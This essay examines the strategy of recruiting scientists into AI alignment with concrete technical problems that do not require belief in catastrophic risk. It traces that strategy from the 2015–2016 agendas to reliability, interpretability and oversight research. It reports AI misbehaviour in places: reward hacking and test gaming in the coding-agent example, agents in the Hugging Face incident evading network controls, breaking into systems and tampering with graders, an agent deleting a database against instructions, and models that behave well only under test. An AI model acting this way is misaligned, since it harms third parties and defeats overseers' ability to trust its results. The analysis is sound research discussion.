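# Recruiting Scientists into AI Alignment Without Requiring Belief in Catastrophic Risk

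## What is the strategy, and where did it come from?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The daily work is technical. Researchers try to stop systems from gaming their instructions, to understand how a trained model's internal workings produce its behaviour (interpretability), and to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot check easily, or cannot check unaided (scalable oversight). The field exists partly because of worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Some people who do or fund alignment research are very worried about this. Many scientists with the skills for the research are not, and some think the worry is silly.

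Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge a research field through recruitment, training, funding and venues. Suppose a field-builder wants a statistician to spend her next three years on alignment. He can make a risk-first pitch, arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe and offering the research as a way to lower the odds. Or he can make a concrete-problems pitch, which presents a technical problem in present systems and requires no view on catastrophic risk. For example, he can point out that speech recognisers do badly on accented speech while assigning high confidence to their transcriptions, and ask whether she would like to work on that. The strategy of recruiting scientists without requiring belief in the risk is to make concrete-problems pitches on purpose.

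The strategy rests on two claims. The first is that some alignment problems are worth solving whatever one believes about catastrophic risk, because the failures involved do damage in ordinary products as well as in catastrophic scenarios. The second is that more scientists will work on these problems if nobody asks them for a view on catastrophe first.

Either claim could be true without the other. The problems might be excellent but attract hardly anyone, because the people willing to change careers for alignment are mostly those who fear a catastrophe. Or the invitations might work very well, but the recruits might spend their time on problems whose solution would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Drift is the movement of a field's effort toward such problems. A failure that takes less effort is relabelling, in which researchers describe their existing work as safety or alignment work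 without changing its content. Since more reliable systems are often more useful, some of the work may also add to capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want.

### Three versions of the strategy

People who make the concrete-problems pitch do not all have the same plan for what comes after it.

Some recruiters start with the technical problem because it is easier to talk about, and plan to raise catastrophic risk once the scientist knows the field. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a personal blog post, takes a somewhat similar approach. It leaves superintelligence and existential risk aside "for now" and bases its case for safety research on the decisions that machine learning systems already make about people's lives. The phrase "for now" suggests that these topics will come up later.

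Others would never mention catastrophic risk. A funder could publish a list of reliability problems and judge proposals on technical merit, without ever asking grantees about extinction. This would reduce catastrophic risk only if whoever wrote the list chose the problems well, because the researchers working on them would not be guided by that risk.

Others hold that AI safety was never mainly about catastrophe, and they see no larger worry behind the invitation to scientists. In their view, systems that fail unpredictably hurt people, engineers ought to prevent that, and the superintelligence scenarios are at best a speculative addition to work that would need doing anyway.

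All of these people could send the statistician exactly the same email. They would judge the result differently. Say she spends ten years teaching medical classifiers to admit uncertainty and never gives catastrophe a thought. Someone who planned to raise the risk later has half failed. Someone who never meant to raise it may be content, provided her methods carry over to far more powerful systems. Someone who thinks safety was always about reliability has simply succeeded, and would find it odd to describe her career as drift. (The versions also differ in candour, since only a person who privately holds the worry can be keeping it back.)

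### The quarrel over superintelligence

The strategy took shape during a debate over whether catastrophic risk from AI was worth working on. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far more intelligent than people could cause disaster if its goal were badly specified. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were also publicly warning about AI around that time.

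Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may colonise Mars in hundreds of years, and overpopulation there may then be a terrible problem, but working on it now would achieve nothing. Ng saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to anything malevolent, and he said of the distant future, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

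Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports it from a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, and in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, Ng applied it explicitly to "evil superintelligence". He also took social harm seriously. He named widespread unemployment as the worst case at a deep learning summit in 2015, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015).

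The Mars comparison combines two complaints, that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Answering the first requires an argument about the future of AI, but someone can answer the second by producing useful work, or at least a list of possible projects, without saying when the danger will arrive.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) was one such list already in circulation. It described research that would help AI systems do what people want. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. They first released the document in January 2015, after a conference whose attendees had contributed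 to the draft. The Future of Life Institute based its open letter of the same name on the document. The letter referred to "concrete research directions" that people could start on at once, and it gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

The document's short-term and long-term halves match closely. In the short-term half, alongside questions about jobs, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Russell and colleagues set out four technical areas. Verification is about whether the engineer built the system right, validity is about whether she built the right system, security is about keeping intruders from manipulating it, and control is about whether she can still fix a system she built wrong. The long-term half covers the same four areas for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The short-term example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean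 up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its own dirt container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The long-term example is much the same mistake with much higher stakes, in which very capable agents manipulate or take direct control of their reward signals.

Russell and colleagues asked readers to grant only that the probability of superhuman AI in the foreseeable future was not negligible. They compared a modest research effort to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. There were precedents for their approach. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2008–09, some years before *Superintelligence* appeared, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, convened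 a panel on long-term AI futures. The panel reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines), but its members still wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex computational systems behave.

Even so, some critics called the 2015 agenda "anti-AI", a charge that Russell and colleagues rejected somewhat heatedly. Comparing safety research to home insurance, even a modest policy, also still requires scientists to consider the possibility of disaster.

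### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did not ask readers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to accept any probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group; John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They supported related work on privacy, fairness, security, misuse and interpretability (which they called transparency), but left it to others.

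Amodei and colleagues discussed Bostrom's scenarios only briefly. They observed that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme cases, such as superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Doing so, they added, could lead to needless speculation and imprecision, a criticism they credited to Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, two of Bostrom's critics. Like Ng's argument, theirs concerned what makes research productive. They did not say that the extreme scenarios were false or unlikely. In their conclusion, they called the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge and thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful.

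The paper sorts its five problems by where the design goes wrong. It centres on the objective function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour and that training pushes the system to maximise. A designer may write the wrong function. She may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Or she may have the right one, but the system causes harm because of what it has not yet learned. The paper illustrates each case with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

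| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective function is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| The objective function is wrong | Reward hacking | Earn its reward for a mess-free room by disabling its own vision, or by covering the mess up |
| The right objective costs too much to consult often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because it cannot ask everyone about every object |
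| The system learns from too little experience or the wrong data | Safe exploration | Experiment with mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system learns from too little experience or the wrong data | Distributional shift | Bring habits from an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Distributional shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use.

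The robot made the paper easy to retell, but the problems were concrete because the paper presented them with candidate methods, known defects and experiments to try. For side effects, an obvious fix is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, using some distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including those made by people in the building. A better approach is to compare the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, where the robot stands still. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping could itself do damage. The penalty also depends on how the state of the world is described, since a spinning fan may count as a constant part of the environment or as one that never stops changing.

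Another idea is to penalise an agent's influence, using an information-theoretic measure called empowerment, which captures how precisely the agent's actions can determine its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so control of it counts as at most one bit, however many homes lose power. A graduate student could start working on defects like this without having any opinion about superintelligence.

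Distributional shift got a more mathematical treatment, since statisticians had worked on it for years. Write $p_0$ for the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ for the distribution that the system meets in use. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is performing badly. If the relation between inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ stays fixed, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, one can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and estimate from the old data how well the model will do on the new. But the variance of this estimate becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. Nobody can test the assumption that the relation stays fixed, either, so the method may fail without warning. As an experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed a speech recogniser, trained on a standard dataset, whose confidence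 would remain accurate on noisy and accented speech. They noted that success would have obvious practical value. The experiment is a very clear example of the strategy's claim about problems, because it tests a safety property that is also a feature customers would pay for.

The five problems were "concrete" because scientists could run experiments on them at once, not because they were already doing great harm. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog, described them as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper gives three trends as reasons to address them: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, was becoming more promising; agents and their environments were getting more complex; and systems were acting with more autonomy. An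 agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why that problem had received so little study. Most of the benefit of the research lay in the future, and readers could decide for themselves how large it would be and how soon it would come.

### What the authors said they wanted

Amodei gave his own account two months later, in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. Amodei had by then moved to OpenAI. Ariel Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. Researcher after researcher had insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but then described work on control, transparency and bias that would also matter for advanced systems, so she wanted to know what the disagreement was about.

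Amodei traced his interest to failures in products. He had worked on speech recognisers that were nearly as good as people on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers and terrible on anything else. At Google he had seen the company's photo software label Black people as gorillas, which he blamed partly on training data that included too few Black people. He found research on such failures scattered across largely unconnected literatures, much of it tied to particular applications. He had also read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He found them thought-provoking, but believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people actually build. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the application-specific research and the writing about machines smarter than people.

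He thought, or at least hoped, that this work bore on catastrophic risk. If an extremely powerful system had the problem of side effects or reward hacking, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He did not rule out such scenarios eventually, and was glad that somebody was thinking about them. His disagreement with those who did was "more tactical". He wanted an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects a flaw, tests for it, finds that the system has only part of it, and tries again. If the work went well, it would "shed light on the longer-term issues". In 2016 that was a conjecture with a decent argument behind it, but nobody had yet solved one of these problems in a weak system and seen the solution hold in a strong one.

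The reception pleased Amodei and seems to have surprised him a little. Journalists wrote about serious engineers getting practical. According to Amodei, Oren Etzioni, by then a prominent sceptic about long-term risk, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei explained that people like Etzioni had largely doubted whether such a vague problem could be worked on, and now there was something a researcher could write a paper about.

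Etzioni's approval fits the Mars comparison rather well, but it is limited evidence that the paper could win over sceptics. He had been calling for safe agents since 1994, so he already agreed that AI systems should avoid accidents, and making a kind remark to a journalist takes much less commitment than working on one of the five problems. Similarly, Baum said in the interview that when he had raised social impacts with fellow engineers, they had seldom argued with him, but had said that it was nice and told him to get back to work. Later critics raised a different concern. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, for example, used real incidents to argue that the paper's vocabulary needed a wider, socio-technical framing.

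People already worried about catastrophe approved as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied the dangers of very advanced AI since long before the paper, at what Amodei and colleagues called a more philosophical level. In its newsletter, it called the proposal a "very promising new AI safety research agenda". Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said he was "very excited" and recommended the paper to anyone wondering whether risks from advanced AI were tractable. He also disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation, so his endorsement is not very independent.

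Those friendships bear on whether the paper was a recruiting device, which people have asked since. At least one author said publicly, the day the paper came out, that he wanted recruits. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman mentioned that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and hoped that the five problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research".

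Amodei described the strategy more loosely, telling Baum that his main goal was to get some good technical research done and then see whether the field needed more people. He thought too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, but he had no great objection if a large fraction of the field kept building better speech systems and left the social impacts to others.

A stronger claim about motive appears in a machine-made summary of *Building Anthropic*, a later conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah went on to help start. The summary calls the paper a consensus-building political project to legitimise safety concerns among researchers. That is plausible enough as a description of what the paper did, but the wording is the summary's and should not be attributed to the founders. In the conversation itself, one founder remembers the paper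 as something like the first mainstream paper on AI safety. In the 2016 statements, the authors gave precision as their reason for leaving catastrophe out, and none of them said the aim was to attract people who would be put off by talk of catastrophe.

They were also open about where they stood. They cited Bostrom, described the work of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, thanked Karnofsky and Dewey by name, and disclosed that Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2013 conversation on strategy between MIRI, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. So at least two of the authors had been discussing the case for catastrophic risk with its leading proponents three years before they wrote a paper that did not depend on it. It is hard to say which of the three versions of the strategy they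 were following, if any, though Amodei's "for now" sounds most like bringing up catastrophic risk later.

### From 2016 to the present

Unlike agendas that kept catastrophe in the background, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) referred to existential safety in its title. It listed both the 2015 priorities and the 2016 paper among related agendas with common themes.

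The nearest thing to a sequel came a year after that. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, included two of the 2016 authors, Steinhardt and Schulman, and offered four problems in place of five:

- robustness, or withstanding attackers and rare events
- monitoring, which covers detecting misuse and finding hidden functions in a model
- alignment, here in the narrower sense of building models that represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify
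- systemic safety, which means using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two lists and finds that the 2016 paper focuses on alignment and robustness, while the later one uses "safety" in a broader sense.

The argument for the work had also changed. Hendrycks and colleagues defined their field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", which comes closer to naming catastrophic risk than the 2016 definition of an accident did. Yet their evidence came from engineering history. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in development. They noted that the internet's designers had given no thought to security, and that decades of patches had not made up for it. They also cited Boeing, which took shortcuts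 on the 737 MAX to keep pace with a competitor; two crashes killed 346 people. Their example of a long-tail case was a stop sign that a car should ignore because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. A reader can accept all of this and conclude that safety research should start early, without considering extinction. The appeal for recruits had also moved into the paper itself, where they argued that a larger safety research community could cope with more of the hazards to come and give regulators ready-made solutions.

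The field has grown a great deal since then. In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time to reduce risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures include policy and other non-technical work as well as research. The guide also cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will be trained in 2026. That estimate counts people entering training rather than jobs, so it can't be added to the full-time total.

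The headcount doesn't show how much of this growth came from the concrete-problems pitch. 80,000 Hours credits part of the growth to the surge of interest in language models and much of the rest to field-building, but it does not separate one kind of pitch from another. It is also a field-builder itself, so it has some stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours counts work as AI safety when it aims at reducing catastrophic risk, so the thousand might not include the statistician who took up accented speech because it was an interesting problem and who still has no view about catastrophe. The guide's own appeal starts from risk, since it recommends field-building as a way to reduce catastrophic risk and names sincere dedication to AI safety as the trait that successful field-builders most have in common.

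## Which alignment problems are worth solving whatever one thinks of the risk?

Work on many alignment problems, like the statistician's work on accented speech, can be justified either by its value for ordinary products or by catastrophic risk. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics. Hendrycks later helped write a post that covers many of the same research areas "from the perspective of existential risk mitigation".

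Two reasons for working on the same problem can still require different work. A customer may be satisfied with good average performance, while someone worried about catastrophe cares most about the worst failure. A company can usually repair the damage from a failure and try again, but some failures would be irreparable. Most faulty software makes the same errors whoever is checking it, but a capable model might strategically adapt its behaviour to the check.

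Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. The labels are therefore a poor way to separate ordinary reasons for alignment work from catastrophic ones. Two researchers may both study today's systems, one because she fears extreme harm from later systems and the other because he thinks the injustices caused by today's could become irreversible. The concrete-problems pitch commits a recruit to working on present systems, but she can hold any view about the timing, certainty and size of the harm.

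### Reliability

Reliability is worth working on because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, keep doing things their users did not want. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. People who worry about catastrophic risk have a further reason to work on reliability, because a more powerful agent with the same weaknesses could do far more damage.

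Measuring reliability is itself a current research problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also tested the models with rephrased instructions and deliberately broken tools. One of their twelve metrics is outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on a fraction $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for that task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because users know what to expect from it. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36.

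Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on the general tasks. Recent models state their confidence more accurately on average, but on the general tasks they have not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. Still, the problem is open, a statistician could start working on it now, and companies would pay for a solution.

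The two reasons begin to diverge in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, who left safety, by which they mean limits on the harm a failure does, out of their overall reliability score. They argued that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic.

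Some invented numbers show how much an average can hide. Suppose an agent makes an ordinary mistake in 1% of its runs, and each mistake costs \$100 to fix. In one run in a million, on average, it also does something nobody can undo. A researcher finds a method that cuts ordinary mistakes to 0.1% but doesn't affect the unrecoverable failure. In the last column, customers like the improved agent so much that they use it ten times as often.

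| | Old method, 1 million runs | New method, 1 million runs | New method, 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unrecoverable failures expected | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one unrecoverable failure | 63% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

Over a million runs, the new method saves \$900,000, so any company would want it. But it does nothing about the unrecoverable failure, and if it makes the agent more popular, that failure becomes nearly certain. However, engineers who investigate every mistake now have 1,000 to read instead of 10,000, so they are more likely to notice a mild early version of the unrecoverable failure, if there is one.

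To be 95% confident from testing alone that such a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without seeing it, since $(1-10^{-6})^{n}$ falls to 0.05 when $n$ is about three million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

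Drawing 10,000 answers to everything is slow, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model, in which harmful answers are common, and corrected for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the real model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's, they draw $k$ answers from the unsafe version and estimate the real model's rate of harm as

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

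where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judging program classes the answer as harmful and 0 if it does not. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. This is the same kind of reweighting that the 2016 paper discussed for distributional shift. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Research on worst-case failures can be justified without appealing to catastrophe, at least for products with very many users, because companies have their own reasons to want it. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures before release. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, fitted a curve to the ten most dangerous queries,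 and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The two reasons still differ over whether people can recover from a failure. A company that finds a one-in-a-million failure in its chatbot can apologise, retrain the model and carry on. The essay *Low stakes alignment* argues that ordinary training for good average performance is enough if no single decision matters much and people can correct the system before anything irreversible happens. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes systems in which a single action could be catastrophic from those in which none could. Daniel Ziegler said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *17* (2022), that a really intelligent system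 with almost any influence on the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions. Someone who takes this seriously will want to predict failures before they occur and limit what any single action can do, even where it would be cheaper to wait for a failure and fix it.

### Interpretability

A good deal of interpretability research is worth doing whatever one thinks of catastrophic risk. Engineers fix a model faster if they can find out why it went wrong, and doctors and bank customers may reasonably want to know why a model reached its decision. People worried about catastrophe also want to examine a model's internal workings because its behaviour in tests may not reveal what it would do in a situation nobody has tested.

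A current problem is to use a model's internals to find behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Angell and colleagues did a modest version of this when they made their unsafe models. They recorded a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the activations as the model generated text. This pushed the model towards harmful answers without retraining.

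The technique needs examples of the harm and a judge that recognises it. This works for a company worried about bomb-making instructions or flattery, because it can collect plenty of examples of both. Someone worried about catastrophe wants assurance that a model has no dangerous tendencies, including ones nobody has described, which is much harder to establish. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, explains in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that training for average performance can leave rare harmful events uncontrolled, and that there are too many possible inputs to search for the ones that would trigger these events.

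Strategic behaviour widens the gap. If a medical classifier misreads one scan in a million, testing more scans will eventually expose the error, because the classifier behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves badly only in real use, three million clean runs provide no assurance. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries came from the same distribution as queries in use. This is sensible for a passive error, but a strategic model could break the assumption by reacting to small differences between tests and real use.

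The two reasons suggest different measures of success. A product team can ask whether a tool helps engineers explain faults they have already noticed. A researcher worried about strategic models might have one team train a hidden fault into a model and ask a second team, knowing nothing about the fault, to find it. Scientists who enjoy puzzles may find the second project more fun, which would help with recruitment.

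### Scalable oversight

Expert time is expensive, and companies already ask AI systems for work that takes experts a long time to check. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up much of what the AI could do for them. A laboratory would like a better option simply because it wants a good accelerator. Someone worried about catastrophe would also want one because people who get used to approving what they don't understand could approve something disastrous.

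One current problem is supervising agents that produce far more text than anyone can read. It became urgent in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main cause, because the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts to make sense of.

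OpenAI uses automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. After the incident, it used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. This is good engineering, and it should help if something similar happens again. But after an unrecoverable failure there would be no chance to improve the monitors, so to prevent one they would have to catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

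The difference is easiest to see with a coding agent, again with invented numbers. A company trains the agent on 1,000 programming tasks and rewards it whenever its code passes the tests. The code passes on 900 tasks, and on 840 of those it is sound. On 50 of the others that passed, the agent found the expected outputs in the test file and wrote code that returns them. On the remaining 10, it passed the tests in a way nobody at the company has thought of.

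Better tests deal with the 50. If the company hides the test file or generates new inputs for every run, memorised outputs stop earning a reward. Customers get a better product, and a manager could reasonably stop there, since the other 10 may cost less than searching for them. But training still rewards those 10, so the agent may learn to cheat more often, and a more capable agent may find exploits that do more harm. Adding more tests helps only to a limited extent, because each one guards only against cheating that its author has imagined.

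Detecting exploits that nobody foresaw is a different research project from detecting known ones. A scientist might collect twelve kinds of known exploit, build a detector using eight, and test it on the other four. Such a detector would help a company avoid shipping code that it wrongly believes to be sound. It would also help people worried about catastrophe, since they can't list every trick a future system might try. Both have reason to fund this work, though the company may want to stop earlier.

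OpenAI found an exploit that better tests of the code would have missed. An agent asked to recreate a software package used a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface to access the original, then submitted a copy. The copy would pass any test of whether the software works, so catching the cheat requires looking at how the agent got its answer. OpenAI also found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that the training then reinforced it.

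METR has since proposed that independent investigators examine the causes of incidents like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its underlying cause. The answers would also help a company that only wants its agents to stop attacking other companies.

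### A model that behaves well only while it is being tested

Some problems are hard to justify working on without appealing to catastrophic risk. The standard example is a model that recognises tests, behaves well during them, and pursues some other aim once people trust it. A few years ago, a scientist who built medical classifiers would have had no reason to worry about this. If her classifier did well on the test set and badly in a hospital, distributional shift was a much better explanation than deception.

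The Hugging Face incident has made part of this problem an ordinary engineering one. OpenAI reports that its agents often reasoned about how the automatic grader would score them, and kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they misunderstood the grader's rules. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, writes in a summary that agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026). A company whose models reason about their tests has to question what its test scores mean, whatever it believes about extinction. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

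But these agents misbehaved during a test, whereas the worry is about models that behave well in tests and misbehave later. Investigators could also see the misbehaviour in the transcripts, and Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is strong evidence that models will cheat a scorer, but much weaker evidence that a model would conceal a harmful aim through months of testing and act on it later. A product team now has good reason to check whether its models can recognise a test. It would need to take catastrophic risk at least somewhat seriously to pay for years of research on a model that passes every check and has never caused trouble.

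Protecting the training process from the model has more fully become an ordinary security problem. *Low stakes alignment* treats a situation as low stakes only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. That condition once sounded like science fiction, but agents have since broken into their developer's research infrastructure, and a security engineer can now work on protecting training without having an opinion about superintelligence.

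### Critch's ranking of research areas

If the two reasons so often favor different problems, a recruiter who cares about catastrophe has to choose which problems to offer. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the *ARCHES* agenda, published a guide to this choice in 2020, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored ten areas on how helpful work in each would be for preventing AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

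| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
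| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Distributional shift and side effects, both from the 2016 list, scored 1 and 4. Fairness, which many people would consider a near-term concern, scored 6. Critch thought technical research would help mainly by making it possible to govern AI. If nobody knows how to make a system fair or explain its decisions, a company can say that regulators are asking for the impossible, which is harder to claim once computer scientists have published methods.

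He objected to robustness research on the grounds that companies will fund it anyway, since they cannot sell unreliable products, and that progress will mostly let them deploy powerful AI sooner. The last column of the example with a million runs illustrates this worry, because the agent gets better, people use it more, and the unrecoverable failure becomes more likely.

Christiano disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He said Critch's argument works if companies deploy a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, since research then changes only when they deploy it. But if they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, progress on reliability makes the systems they deploy more reliable. He also said that many people, unlike Critch, expect much of the harm to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem had they seen it in training.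 He wrote that the goal of robustness research is basically to check that a property tested in training will hold in use. Critch replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions, so a fixed level was roughly the right model.

The evidence since then favours Christiano a little. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. This suggests that companies don't always wait for high reliability. It doesn't refute Critch, since the required level may be low when someone is checking. Critch's general point about incentives also stands. If companies will fund work on a problem anyway, recruiting one more scientist to it does less to prevent a catastrophe than the problem's importance suggests.

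### Do the 2016 problems fit real failures?

Critch doubted that some of the 2016 problems had much to do with catastrophe. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases and argued that the problems fit present-day failures poorly. If they are right, the concrete-problems pitch to scientists is somewhat weaker, since it depends on the work helping with ordinary failures too.

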